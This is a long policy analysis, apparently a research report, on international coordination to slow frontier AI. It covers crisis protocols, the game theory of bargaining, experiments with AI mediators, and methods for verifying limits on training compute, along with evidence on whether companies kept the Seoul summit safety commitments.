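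Such a protocol would depend on governments' powers at home. Chatham House wants governments to be able to demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions once a defined trigger occurs, with courts and transparency rules to prevent abuse. It wants developers to build circuit breakers, which block certain dangerous outputs, and kill switches, which shut down or pause a system. It also recommends crisis exercises and emergency contacts between officials, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis.

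Much of this work suits small groups better than large summits. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published during the New Delhi summit, argued that experts and regional groups should develop and test solutions that larger gatherings could later spread. It warned that a crisis may come before effective international rules can be built, and urged supporters of such rules to have plans ready.

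Supporters of all three tools can use this argument to answer the sceptics, because work that achieves nothing for years could matter a great deal in a crisis. A party that wins no seats may still have drafted a bill that a frightened parliament can pass. Officials who met at an unsuccessful summit may know whom to call. Software that searches a draft treaty for loopholes may be most useful when negotiators have only a few days to read it.

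But preparation can fail when people need it. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to restore it, but contacts through it remained limited, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. An AI channel could fail in the same way if an incident happened during a dispute over Taiwan. Chatham House's proposed response teams would start among allies that already share intelligence, which is practical but leaves out China.

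The two governments would also have to agree on what had happened. Chatham House notes that disputes over the origin of COVID-19 fed conspiracy theories and political division, and made it harder to respond better to the next pandemic. An AI attack could cause a similar dispute if the country it came from refused to release the logs. A crisis may also help people who have prepared a very different plan, such as a crash programme to reach superintelligence before China.

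### Evidence that would separate the two views

Both sides expect governments to act after a crisis, so another agreement that follows an incident would not settle the argument. Evidence on whether earlier work changed what governments did would be more useful.

| Evidence | What sceptics should expect | What supporters of early work should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the text | Officials write it after the crisis to suit the interests of the great powers | Important passages come from earlier drafts, expert meetings or summit texts |
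| Speed after similar incidents | Prepared and unprepared governments take about as long | Prepared governments act sooner |
| Content after similar incidents | The size of the shock and the balance of power explain the differences | Prepared governments adopt stricter or more workable rules |
| People involved | Trade and security officials do the work without specialist help | Staff from safety institutes and unofficial talks have important roles |

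The speed and content of the response would be the most convincing evidence but the hardest to compare, because few AI incidents are alike and governments that prepare may already care more about the risk. The origin of a text is easier to trace. If the United States and China publish rules for their incident channel, researchers can compare the reporting thresholds and deadlines with earlier proposals. Similar wording alone would be weak evidence, since two groups can reach the same sensible rule independently. Drafts or testimony from the negotiators would be stronger evidence, though both governments may keep these secret for years.

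## Is the obstacle the cost of bargaining or a conflict of interests?

Coordination technology helps most if there is a possible deal that rival governments or companies would each prefer to racing, and would keep. The difficulty is then finding the terms, and software that speeds up talks or protects secrets can help. The technology helps much less if one side would break any deal it signed, or prefers racing to every deal the other would accept, because better software would only bring the broken deal or the refusal sooner.

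### Choosing a deal and keeping it

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) argues that almost every attempt at cooperation between states involves both difficulties, one after the other. States first bargain over which of several possible agreements to adopt, then have to enforce it even though each could gain for a while by cheating. Models with only a choice between pausing and racing, such as the stag hunt or the prisoner's dilemma, leave out the bargaining. In practice, a pause in AI development could vary in how long it lasts, which computers it covers and who inspects them.

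In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals, and each state prefers a different one. Both hold out, even though having no agreement harms them both, until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the deal they agreed on.

If neither state expects any deal to last, neither has a reason to bargain seriously. They may refuse to talk, discuss how to make monitoring possible, or sign something vague for political purposes. Software that finds good terms is of little use to them until they can check compliance. Studies of past negotiations usually find quarrels over terms and little fear of cheating, but that may be because states rarely start serious talks when they expect cheating.

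Caring about the future makes a deal easier to enforce, but Fearon finds that it also makes states bargain harder, because a favourable term is worth more the longer it lasts. In one of his examples, the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one, and leaders discount future benefits by 10 percent a year. In the slowest version of the bargaining, they have about a 63 percent chance of agreeing within a year. With a discount rate of 5 percent, his formula gives a chance of about 39 percent. A treaty on superintelligence might fix the balance of power for decades, so both sides would have good reason to hold out for better terms.

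Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union shows both difficulties. In the 1950s the Soviets rejected inspections on their territory, and Fearon describes that decade's talks as not serious, especially on the American side. In 1963 the two countries agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each could detect from a distance. Satellites then let each side monitor the other's missiles, and in the next round of talks they argued mainly over which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

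Yet Fearon doubts that monitoring was the main obstacle even in the 1950s. In 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was holding out for better terms. He wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. The United States now has a similar hope of staying ahead in AI, and a mediator can do little when a government expects its position to improve.

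Trade talks also suggest that delay can be a tactic. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only just before the American president's authority to negotiate expired in 1967. They could have exchanged the same offers much earlier. If AI delegates make it easier to keep talking, governments may hold out longer because they lose less by waiting.

### The limits of a neutral mediator

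Two sides can also fail to reach a deal that both would keep, because each has a reason to misrepresent the terms it would accept. Suppose China would admit inspectors to some data centres if the United States relaxed its controls on chip exports. China gains by exaggerating how much inspections would hurt it, and the United States gains by understating how much it wants them.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that mediation cannot remove this problem. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know privately what an object is worth to them, and either might value it more. If both take part voluntarily and pursue their own interests, and nobody else puts in money, no procedure can ensure that they trade every time the buyer values the object more.

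In the standard example, each side's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Both write down a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In the linear equilibrium, the buyer offers two-thirds of his value plus 1/12, and the seller asks for two-thirds of hers plus 1/4. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone. If the object is worth 0.3 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer, she asks for 0.45, he offers 0.55, and they trade at 0.50. If it is worth 0.4 to her and 0.6 to him, she asks for about 0.52 and he offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and lose a joint gain of 0.2.

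In the linear equilibrium, the buyer and seller trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Their average combined gain is 9/64, compared with 1/6 if they traded whenever the buyer's value was higher, so they realise 27/32 of the possible gains.

| Arrangement | Share of worthwhile trades made | Share of possible gains realised |
|---|---|---|
| Both values are known to everyone | 100% | 100% |
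| Linear equilibrium | 56% | 84% |
| A mediator names a price of 0.5, which each side can take or leave | 50% | 75% |

The 44 percent of worthwhile trades that fail are those with the least to gain, so the two sides lose only 16 percent of the possible gains. With a fixed price of 0.5, nobody can gain by lying, but the two sides miss half the worthwhile trades.

No neutral mediator can do better than 27/32 in this example. An AI system that hears both sides in confidence faces the same limit, because each side still decides what to tell it. But it may help negotiators get closer to that limit, since they can fall short of it for other reasons. The sealed-price game has an equilibrium in which nobody trades because each side expects the other to make an offer it could not accept, and real negotiators can lose their tempers or run out of time.

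An outsider could make every worthwhile trade happen by paying both sides to be honest, but the subsidy would average 1/6, which is as much as the average gain from trade. A more promising method is to check the private information instead of asking for it. If an AI auditor could read both sides' records, as some of Forethought's designs would allow, lying would no longer help. But even the best auditor would not find a record of how much a president values being ahead.

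The theorem also assumes that the parties are unsure whether a worthwhile trade exists. If everyone knew that the object was worth at least 0.6 to the buyer and at most 0.4 to the seller, a mediator could set a price of 0.5 and both would gain from trading. Similarly, if Washington and Beijing both knew that a particular six-month pause was better for each of them than a race, secrecy about how much better would not have to prevent the pause. They might still argue about the terms, and each would need to believe that the other would keep them.

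### Differing opinions and opposed interests

The best-known experiment on AI mediation is about opinions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Each member of a small group privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system treated these predicted rankings as votes, showed the group the winning statement, and revised it after members criticised it.

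In 75 groups, a sixth person acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time and the human's 44 percent. The human mediators were not professionals, so this result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced diplomat.

The discussions also changed people's positions. To measure agreement, Tessler and colleagues subtracted the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Agreement did not change among another 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions. Positions converged about as much when groups preferred a human mediator's statement, so the method of private consultation may matter more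 than the AI.

The team repeated the experiment in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, but views on Brexit did not change. This supports the original result, though a replication by independent researchers would be stronger evidence. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* observes that relatively little empirical work has examined how well language models support deliberation. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, accepts the findings as statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships involved in democratic debate.

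For rival governments, the more serious limitation is that nobody in these groups gained from another member's loss. The participants had no secret bargaining limits to protect and no promise to keep afterwards. Tessler and colleagues suggest contract negotiations as a possible use, but they also say that participants must be prepared to contribute in good faith, and each side in a contract negotiation can profit from acting in bad faith.

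Taiwan has used a simpler tool, Pol.is, on a dispute where money was at stake. Pol.is lets people submit short statements and vote on those of others. It then groups people by their votes and displays the statements that win support in every group. In 2015 vTaiwan, a consultation process that volunteers built with the government, used Pol.is to discuss the ride-hailing company Uber. Supporters and opponents of Uber agreed on points such as insurance for passengers and fair treatment of taxi drivers. In 2016 the government created a new category of taxi that passengers could book through an app.

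The conflict between Uber and the taxi trade continued. Uber suspended its service in February 2017 after the government sharply raised fines for unlicensed transport, and returned two months later using licensed rental cars. In 2019 the government tightened the rules on rental cars too, and Uber moved towards working with taxis. Pol.is helped show what the public would accept, but most of the people voting were not parties to the conflict. The government could also impose a solution on both sides, which no authority can do to the United States and China.

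*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested an AI system that prepares people before a negotiation begins. The system predicted people's preferences more accurately than human mediators did, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95. People who used either kind of mediator reported more trust and confidence. These results measure how ready people felt to negotiate, not whether they reached better agreements.

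*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) studies a situation closer to a conflict of interests. Human sellers argued over a purchase with an AI buyer, with either no mediator, another participant recruited online as mediator, or an AI mediator. The AI mediator used one model to follow the conversation and decide when to step in, and a larger one to write the messages. Its instructions were to be neutral and to guide the parties to a voluntary agreement.

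The title's claim that AI mediators calm disputes and create value is plausible for consumer complaints, where anger can prevent a settlement that suits both sides. But the buyer in this experiment was software playing a fixed role, with no money to lose and no domestic opponents, and neither side could start an arms race if the talks failed.

### When talking is free and cooperation still fails

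Laboratory games about climate change separate the two obstacles more clearly, because the players can communicate with almost no effort. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each for a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15.

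Before buying chips, students proposed a target for their group and made non-binding pledges of how many chips they would contribute. Some groups knew that the threshold was exactly 150 chips, while the others knew only that it lay in a range around 150.

| Threshold in chips | Groups that were certain to avoid the loss | Students who contributed at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
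| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 condition each had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. With the slightly wider range of 140 to 160, every group suffered it.

The change is sudden because it depends on whether one more chip is worth its €1 price. Suppose a group has nearly reached the top of the range and one student is deciding whether to buy another chip. If the range is 10 chips wide, the chip cuts the risk of losing €15 by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50. It also pays back €0.05, so it is worth €1.55 in total and the student should buy it. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip cuts the risk by only five points and is worth €0.80 in total, so the student does better by keeping the euro. The chip stops being worth its price when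 the range is wider than about 15.8 chips. In narrower ranges, cooperation is stable if everyone expects it, as in a stag hunt, while in wider ranges the students are in a prisoner's dilemma.

Every group had the same chance to talk, and in every condition the group as a whole would have been better off avoiding the loss, so an easier way to exchange proposals would not have saved the groups that failed. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication helped cooperative players keep investing when their group fell behind, but had no effect on genuine free riders.

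Uncertainty about the size of the loss did much less harm to cooperation. In an earlier experiment, reported in Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), groups still cooperated when they did not know how bad the disaster would be, as long as they knew where the threshold was.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether a warning halfway through a game could restore cooperation. They gave 240 people $40 each and had them play ten rounds in groups of six. Players lost 90 percent of their remaining money if their group's contributions fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest initially knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned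 that the range was narrower.

| What the groups knew | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|
| The threshold was $120 | 90% |
| It was between $0 and $240 throughout | 30% |
| A warning narrowed it to between $84 and $156 | 40% |
| A warning narrowed it to between $108 and $132 | 70% |

The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The share of groups reaching $120 rose from 30 to 70 percent, but this was not statistically significant with only ten groups in each condition. Even after the precise warning, only 20 percent of groups contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe, although this would have cost each player just $22.

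### A danger nobody can locate

The threshold is much more uncertain for AI than in these games. Researchers do not know how capable a system must be before people could lose control of it, and some doubt that such a point exists. An incident such as the July attack on Hugging Face shows that AI agents can do serious damage, but not how close the next, more dangerous level is, so it is more like the wide warning in Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment than the precise one.

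AI is also harder than the climate game in two ways. A group of students could make up for one selfish member, but a single country might cross an AI threshold by itself. Students who refused to contribute saved a few euros, while a government that races may hope for lasting dominance.

A larger possible loss, by contrast, should make cooperation easier to sustain. On Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, a loss of €100 instead of €15 would make cooperation stable for ranges up to about 105 chips wide, which includes even the widest range they tested. Governments that believed AI could kill most of their citizens might therefore hold back even if they were very uncertain about when it could do so. Nobody has tested this with such high stakes. It also depends on governments taking the danger seriously, a condition that Roussel and colleagues' model of the AI race also implies.

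The events of 2026 suggest that talking was not the main difficulty. Company heads quickly endorsed slower development, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI committed to it. The US and China quickly agreed on an incident channel but left its terms open, as Fearon would expect of governments that doubt they can enforce anything more precise. This is only modest evidence, because an early stage of negotiation would look much the same.

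The obstacle probably differs between agreements. For a common test or a form for reporting incidents, the main task is settling many technical details, so mediation software could save real time. For a pause in the most advanced AI work, where cheating is more tempting, tools that help rivals detect cheating or agree on how dangerous a system is look more valuable than tools that help them bargain.

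### A test with real rivals

Better evidence would come from negotiations between competing organisations with money at stake. Before the talks, each side would give an independent auditor a sealed statement of the worst terms it would accept. The organisers would then randomly assign each pair to an AI mediator, a professional human mediator or no mediator. The auditor would record whether the two sides reached a deal, what it was worth to them, and whether they had kept it a year later.

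The sealed limits would let researchers tell the explanations apart. If many talks failed although both sides would have accepted the same terms, bargaining was the obstacle. The experiment would then show how many of those deals the AI mediator saved. If the limits rarely overlapped, the two sides' interests were too far apart. If the rivals signed deals and then broke them, the problem was enforcement. The limits would have to stay secret even after the talks, because a company that feared disclosure might misstate its limit to the auditor as well.

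To reliably detect a rise in the rate of agreement from 50 to 70 percent, such an experiment would need roughly 90 negotiations under each condition, far more than the leading AI companies could provide. The organisers would have to start with ordinary commercial disputes, such as those over patents or supply contracts. The AI companies could then try whichever system worked best on a question with a measurable cost to each of them, such as how many weeks of outside testing a new model should undergo before release.

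## Can countries check compliance without giving up secrets?

Before a country slows its AI work, it will want to know that its rival has slowed down too. The best evidence is close to the rival's most valuable secrets, which are its training code, data and model weights. China in particular resists inspections that would reach these. A useful check therefore has to show whether a country is keeping the rules and reveal as little else as possible.

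*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four checks. Two establish whether a country trained its declared models in the way it claims, and whether those models meet the agreed rules, such as passing a safety test. The other two look for undeclared work, either in known data centres or on a large stock of hidden chips. The system is only as reliable as its weakest check. Perfect records of every declared training run would give little assurance if a country could secretly keep 100,000 chips.

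Their study, a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months. Some promises fall outside that scope, such as November's understanding on military AI between the US and China. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Counting chips would not help, because how much computing a weapon's software uses does not show whether an officer approved the strike.

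### From a limit to a number of chips

Most proposals limit the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the limits in four proposed agreements. The strictest would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, another those above 10²⁵, and two those above 10²⁷. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10²⁵, but it relies on companies to report their own figures, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

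Such a limit can be expressed in terms of the Nvidia H100, a chip that analysts use as a standard unit. At the precision common in training, an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assuming they achieve 40 percent of that speed, each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ per day. A run of 10²⁵ operations therefore takes about 289,000 chip-days, which is 10,000 chips for 29 days.

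| Limit on training | 1,000 chips reach it in | 10,000 chips reach it in | 100,000 chips reach it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ operations | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

At 30 percent of peak speed, each of these times would be a third longer, while faster chips would shorten them. A high limit is easier to check because only a very large facility could break it within a reasonable time. A low limit covers more potentially dangerous training, but checkers would have to find much smaller groups of chips.

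### Sales records and chip locations

The least intrusive method is to count the chips. This is practical for new chips because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines essential for chipmaking. A treaty body could record each chip as it left the factory and track it to a registered data centre.

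Chips already in use are harder to count. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million. A single owner who could run a million H100s together would reach 10²⁷ operations in 29 days. The missing chips probably have many owners, but nobody can yet confirm that.

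Sales records reveal little beyond who buys from whom. Ansari considers trade data analysis ready for use now and a full chip registry achievable in the near term. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, also hold billing and electricity data that show roughly what their customers are doing. Software has used such data to identify AI training with 95 percent accuracy without reading customers' code. It did so under cooperative conditions, and researchers have not systematically tested whether it is as accurate when customers try to mislead it.

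Paper records can also be wrong about where a chip ends up. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If all of them matched the H100's performance and worked together, they could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 64 days.

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Timings from several servers narrow the area. This reveals roughly where the chip is but nothing about what it is computing. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

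Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank, compared five kinds of location check. They found that only signal timing and physical inspection were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. This is good evidence for using timing against smugglers, although the researchers told Tavenner that the method has serious limitations.

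The US Congress is close to requiring location checks. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but it is not yet law. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad.

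How much the act achieves will depend on the mechanism the department chooses. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists signal timing and on-site audits, but also lets an American company certify that it still controls its chips. The committee's version calls the audits "periodic". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that this wording does not guarantee the random or short-notice visits that nuclear inspectors use. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that a built-in location check could make chips less secure. The act covers only chips abroad, so China would learn nothing from it about American data centres.

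### What satellites and power meters can find

A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. In one test, a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten treat 10,000 chips as roughly the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. They acknowledge that this figure rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

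Satellites can observe a site without the country's permission, but they show only the outside of buildings. Electricity records, which require the cooperation of power companies, can show that a site uses a lot of power day and night, but factories and cryptocurrency mines do too. One study estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Investigators might be able to visit every site above 10 megawatts, but hardly every site above 0.1. Ansari found no published study of how often investigators using power readings would mistake other work for AI training.

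Whether this is good enough depends on the limit. A hidden site with just under 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in a month, but it would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷, by which time its model would probably be obsolete. If a government actively concealed a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think checkers could not rule out one with as many as 100,000 chips, which could break even the highest limit in 289 days.

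Better algorithms weaken these checks over time. Suppose researchers halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁷ operations to train takes 1.25 × 10²⁶, and 10,000 chips can train it in one year instead of eight. To cover equally dangerous models, the limit would have to fall to an eighth of its original level, and inspectors would have to look for smaller sites. This rate is invented, but any steady improvement eventually has the same effect.

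Spreading chips across many sites similarly weakens the search for large buildings. If a developer splits 100,000 chips among 100 sites, each site has 1,000 chips and draws about 1 megawatt. A complete chip registry would still include all 100,000, but satellites might find none of the sites. Training across long distances is still less advanced than training in one place. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, according to Ansari, but leading models are far larger.

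### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Inspectors can enter a building, count its chips and compare them with the registry. Ansari considers this ready for use. But visits take a lot of labour and show only what is there that day, and inspectors cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. Inspectors may also learn how the host arranges and connects its machines, which is commercially valuable information. The most demanding audits, which combine short-notice visits with hardware tests and continuous monitoring, are not yet feasible.

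Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar conflict between access and secrecy. Under the New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, inspectors could choose a missile at a declared base and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads first, so the inspectors learned how many there were without seeing how they were built. The two countries carried out more than 300 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020.

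Inspectors could count chips in a data centre much as they counted covered warheads under New START, and the host could cover sensitive equipment in the same way. New START limited the number of warheads, so inspectors could check compliance directly by counting them, but counting chips doesn't show whether they have trained a forbidden model. Secrets would therefore be easier to protect under an agreement that limited how many chips each country could run than under one that limited training.

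Staff at AI companies may know about violations that visitors cannot see. Baker and colleagues judge whistleblower programmes simple enough to start now, although nobody knows how well they would work. If 200 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. If only 20 people know, it falls to 18 percent. Whistleblowers, like satellites, are therefore most useful for detecting large projects.

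In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling and sent it to the House, according to New Kerala (2026). A treaty would have to go further and protect people who report their own government, and it would need rules on what they may disclose. Baker and colleagues suggest private reports that cover only the suspected violation, so that a whistleblower does not also reveal the company's research to a rival.

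### Checks on the chips themselves

A chip could keep a record of its own work and report it in a form that outsiders can verify. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and a determined government could defeat them. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure versions and another four years to deploy them widely. If they began now, secure versions would be in widespread use some time between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

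Such chips could give inspectors the most detailed view of any method, but each government would have to trust the company that made them. China and the United States each have reason to suspect hidden functions in the other's chips. Baker and colleagues therefore also consider devices that both sides could examine and attach to existing chips. Some would read the data passing between chips, while others would measure power use.

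*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the single connection between a data centre and the outside world. The method does not need a processor that both sides trust, and it produces evidence that checkers can compare with the host's account of its work. It does not find undeclared chips, so it would complement a chip registry rather than replace one.

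A developer can let others check what it trained by saving copies of the model's weights at regular intervals, along with a record of the data it used. The checker then reruns a random sample of the intervals and compares the results with the saved weights. If 50 out of 1,000 intervals have false records, and a rerun always exposes a false record, checking 60 intervals at random gives about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The reruns could take place on a neutral group of computers that both sides guard, so that the weights never reach the rival. Ansari rates the method as still needing research.

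Checkers would also want to confirm that the declared jobs account for all the computation the chips did. On the earlier assumptions, 10,000 chips perform about 10²⁵ operations in a month. If power sensors can estimate that total only to within 10 percent, about 10²⁴ operations could go undetected, which is as many as the strictest proposed limit allows. The same error would hardly matter under a limit of 10²⁷.

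### Confidential AI auditors

A confidential AI auditor would read the records that a company cannot show a human inspector from a rival country. In Forethought's design, the two sides jointly hire the auditor and agree on its questions, such as whether the company has trained any model above the limit since January. The auditor reviews all the company's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. Its report answers the questions and states how complete its access was and whether it found attempts to distort its conclusions. Both sides receive the report, and the auditor's servers then delete the data.

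If this works, the rival learns only the answers. Answers to narrow questions could still reveal a lot, so the two sides would have to limit what they asked. The company would also need proof that the system had deleted its data and had not sent any elsewhere. Forethought hopes that later versions could run on hardware that provides this proof, so that neither side has to trust whoever operates the auditor.

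The auditor cannot examine an undeclared data centre, so it would still depend on a registry and satellites. It would also have to be extremely reliable. If it audited 100 data centres a month and wrongly reported a violation in 1 percent of audits, it would make about one false accusation a month. In a tense period, that could do more harm than having no auditor.

Forethought suggests starting with prototypes and with legal or financial audits, where mistakes are less dangerous. As of late 2026, the confidential auditor is still a design, and no governments are known to have used one to check an agreement.

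### Whether verification has to come first

The employees who signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They want this work to start before any agreement to slow down. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts favour a deal like those in nuclear arms control.

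Baker and colleagues also favour starting early, because investment and trials now would determine whether negotiators have tested tools or only early designs. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, add that verification could widen the range of risks on which the US and China can cooperate.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) accepts that many of the ideal verification tools do not exist, but argues that giving inspectors greater access can often make up for this. For example, a government that lets inspectors stay in its data centres has less need for chips that automatically record how they are used. On this view, the main obstacle is a lack of political will, because governments that want an agreement badly enough will find a way to check compliance.

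Nvidia's conduct in 2026 offers some support for that view. In March, an industry group that includes Nvidia called the proposed chip-tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that in November Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could track chips. The staff had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

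On 30 November, with the act close to passing, Nvidia said it would require some foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips for US government audits. Eastland reports that Nvidia called the technology new, but the timing suggests that political pressure at least hastened its use.

New START also shows that inspections can end even when the method works. The method of counting covered warheads had not failed, but inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, during the war in Ukraine.

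Which side is right depends largely on the limit. Breaking a 10²⁷ limit would take so many chips that records, satellites and inspectors would have a good chance of detecting it, so two willing governments could begin with these existing methods. A site with 1,000 chips could break a 10²⁴ limit in a month, and there may be thousands of data centres of that size, too many for inspectors to watch even if both governments cooperated. An agreement that strict would first need a nearly complete record of where the chips are, or much better ways to find them.

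Even a perfect check can only detect a violation; it can't enforce the agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, reports apparent violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto action against themselves. In an agreement between the two, the most likely penalty for cheating is that the other side stops complying too. For that threat to matter, cheating would have to be detected while the forbidden training is still under way.

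Export controls may provide the first large trial of these methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that checks on exported chips could strengthen American enforcement now and later help monitor international agreements. A trial would show how often the checks fail and what they cost. But the checks would first be used to keep advanced chips out of China, which could make China less willing to accept them later in a treaty.

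## Do summit promises change what companies and governments do?

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish policies on severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. This promise is easier to check than a limit on computing, because anyone can look up whether a company published its policy. The commitments are therefore the best evidence so far on whether AI summits change what companies do.

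The companies also promised to assess their most advanced models before release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep it below their threshold for intolerable risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such rules if-then commitments, meaning that a company takes certain precautions if a model shows a certain dangerous ability. Each company chose its own thresholds, and the commitments set no penalty for ignoring them.

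### Which companies the summit could have influenced

Sixteen companies signed in Seoul and four joined later. Twelve of the twenty had published a policy on severe risks by March 2025, according to METR (2025), a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The remaining two, IBM and Samsung, had published other documents about AI safety, but no such policy.

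A stricter count by the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the original sixteen companies had missed at least one part of the promise by the deadline. The group gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F.

The forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* pointed out at the time that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had such policies when they signed. Their policies are therefore weak evidence about the summit's influence, although Google DeepMind published its own only four days before the meeting and may have hurried to do so. Of the other seventeen signers, nine wrote a policy afterwards and eight did not.

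The timing suggests the deadline mattered to those nine companies. More than half of the twelve policies date from 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). METR had counted all twelve by March, so at least seven companies must have published theirs in the first three months of the year, around the time of the Paris summit. European law was also about to require similar documents, but only from August, so a company that cared only about the law could have waited.

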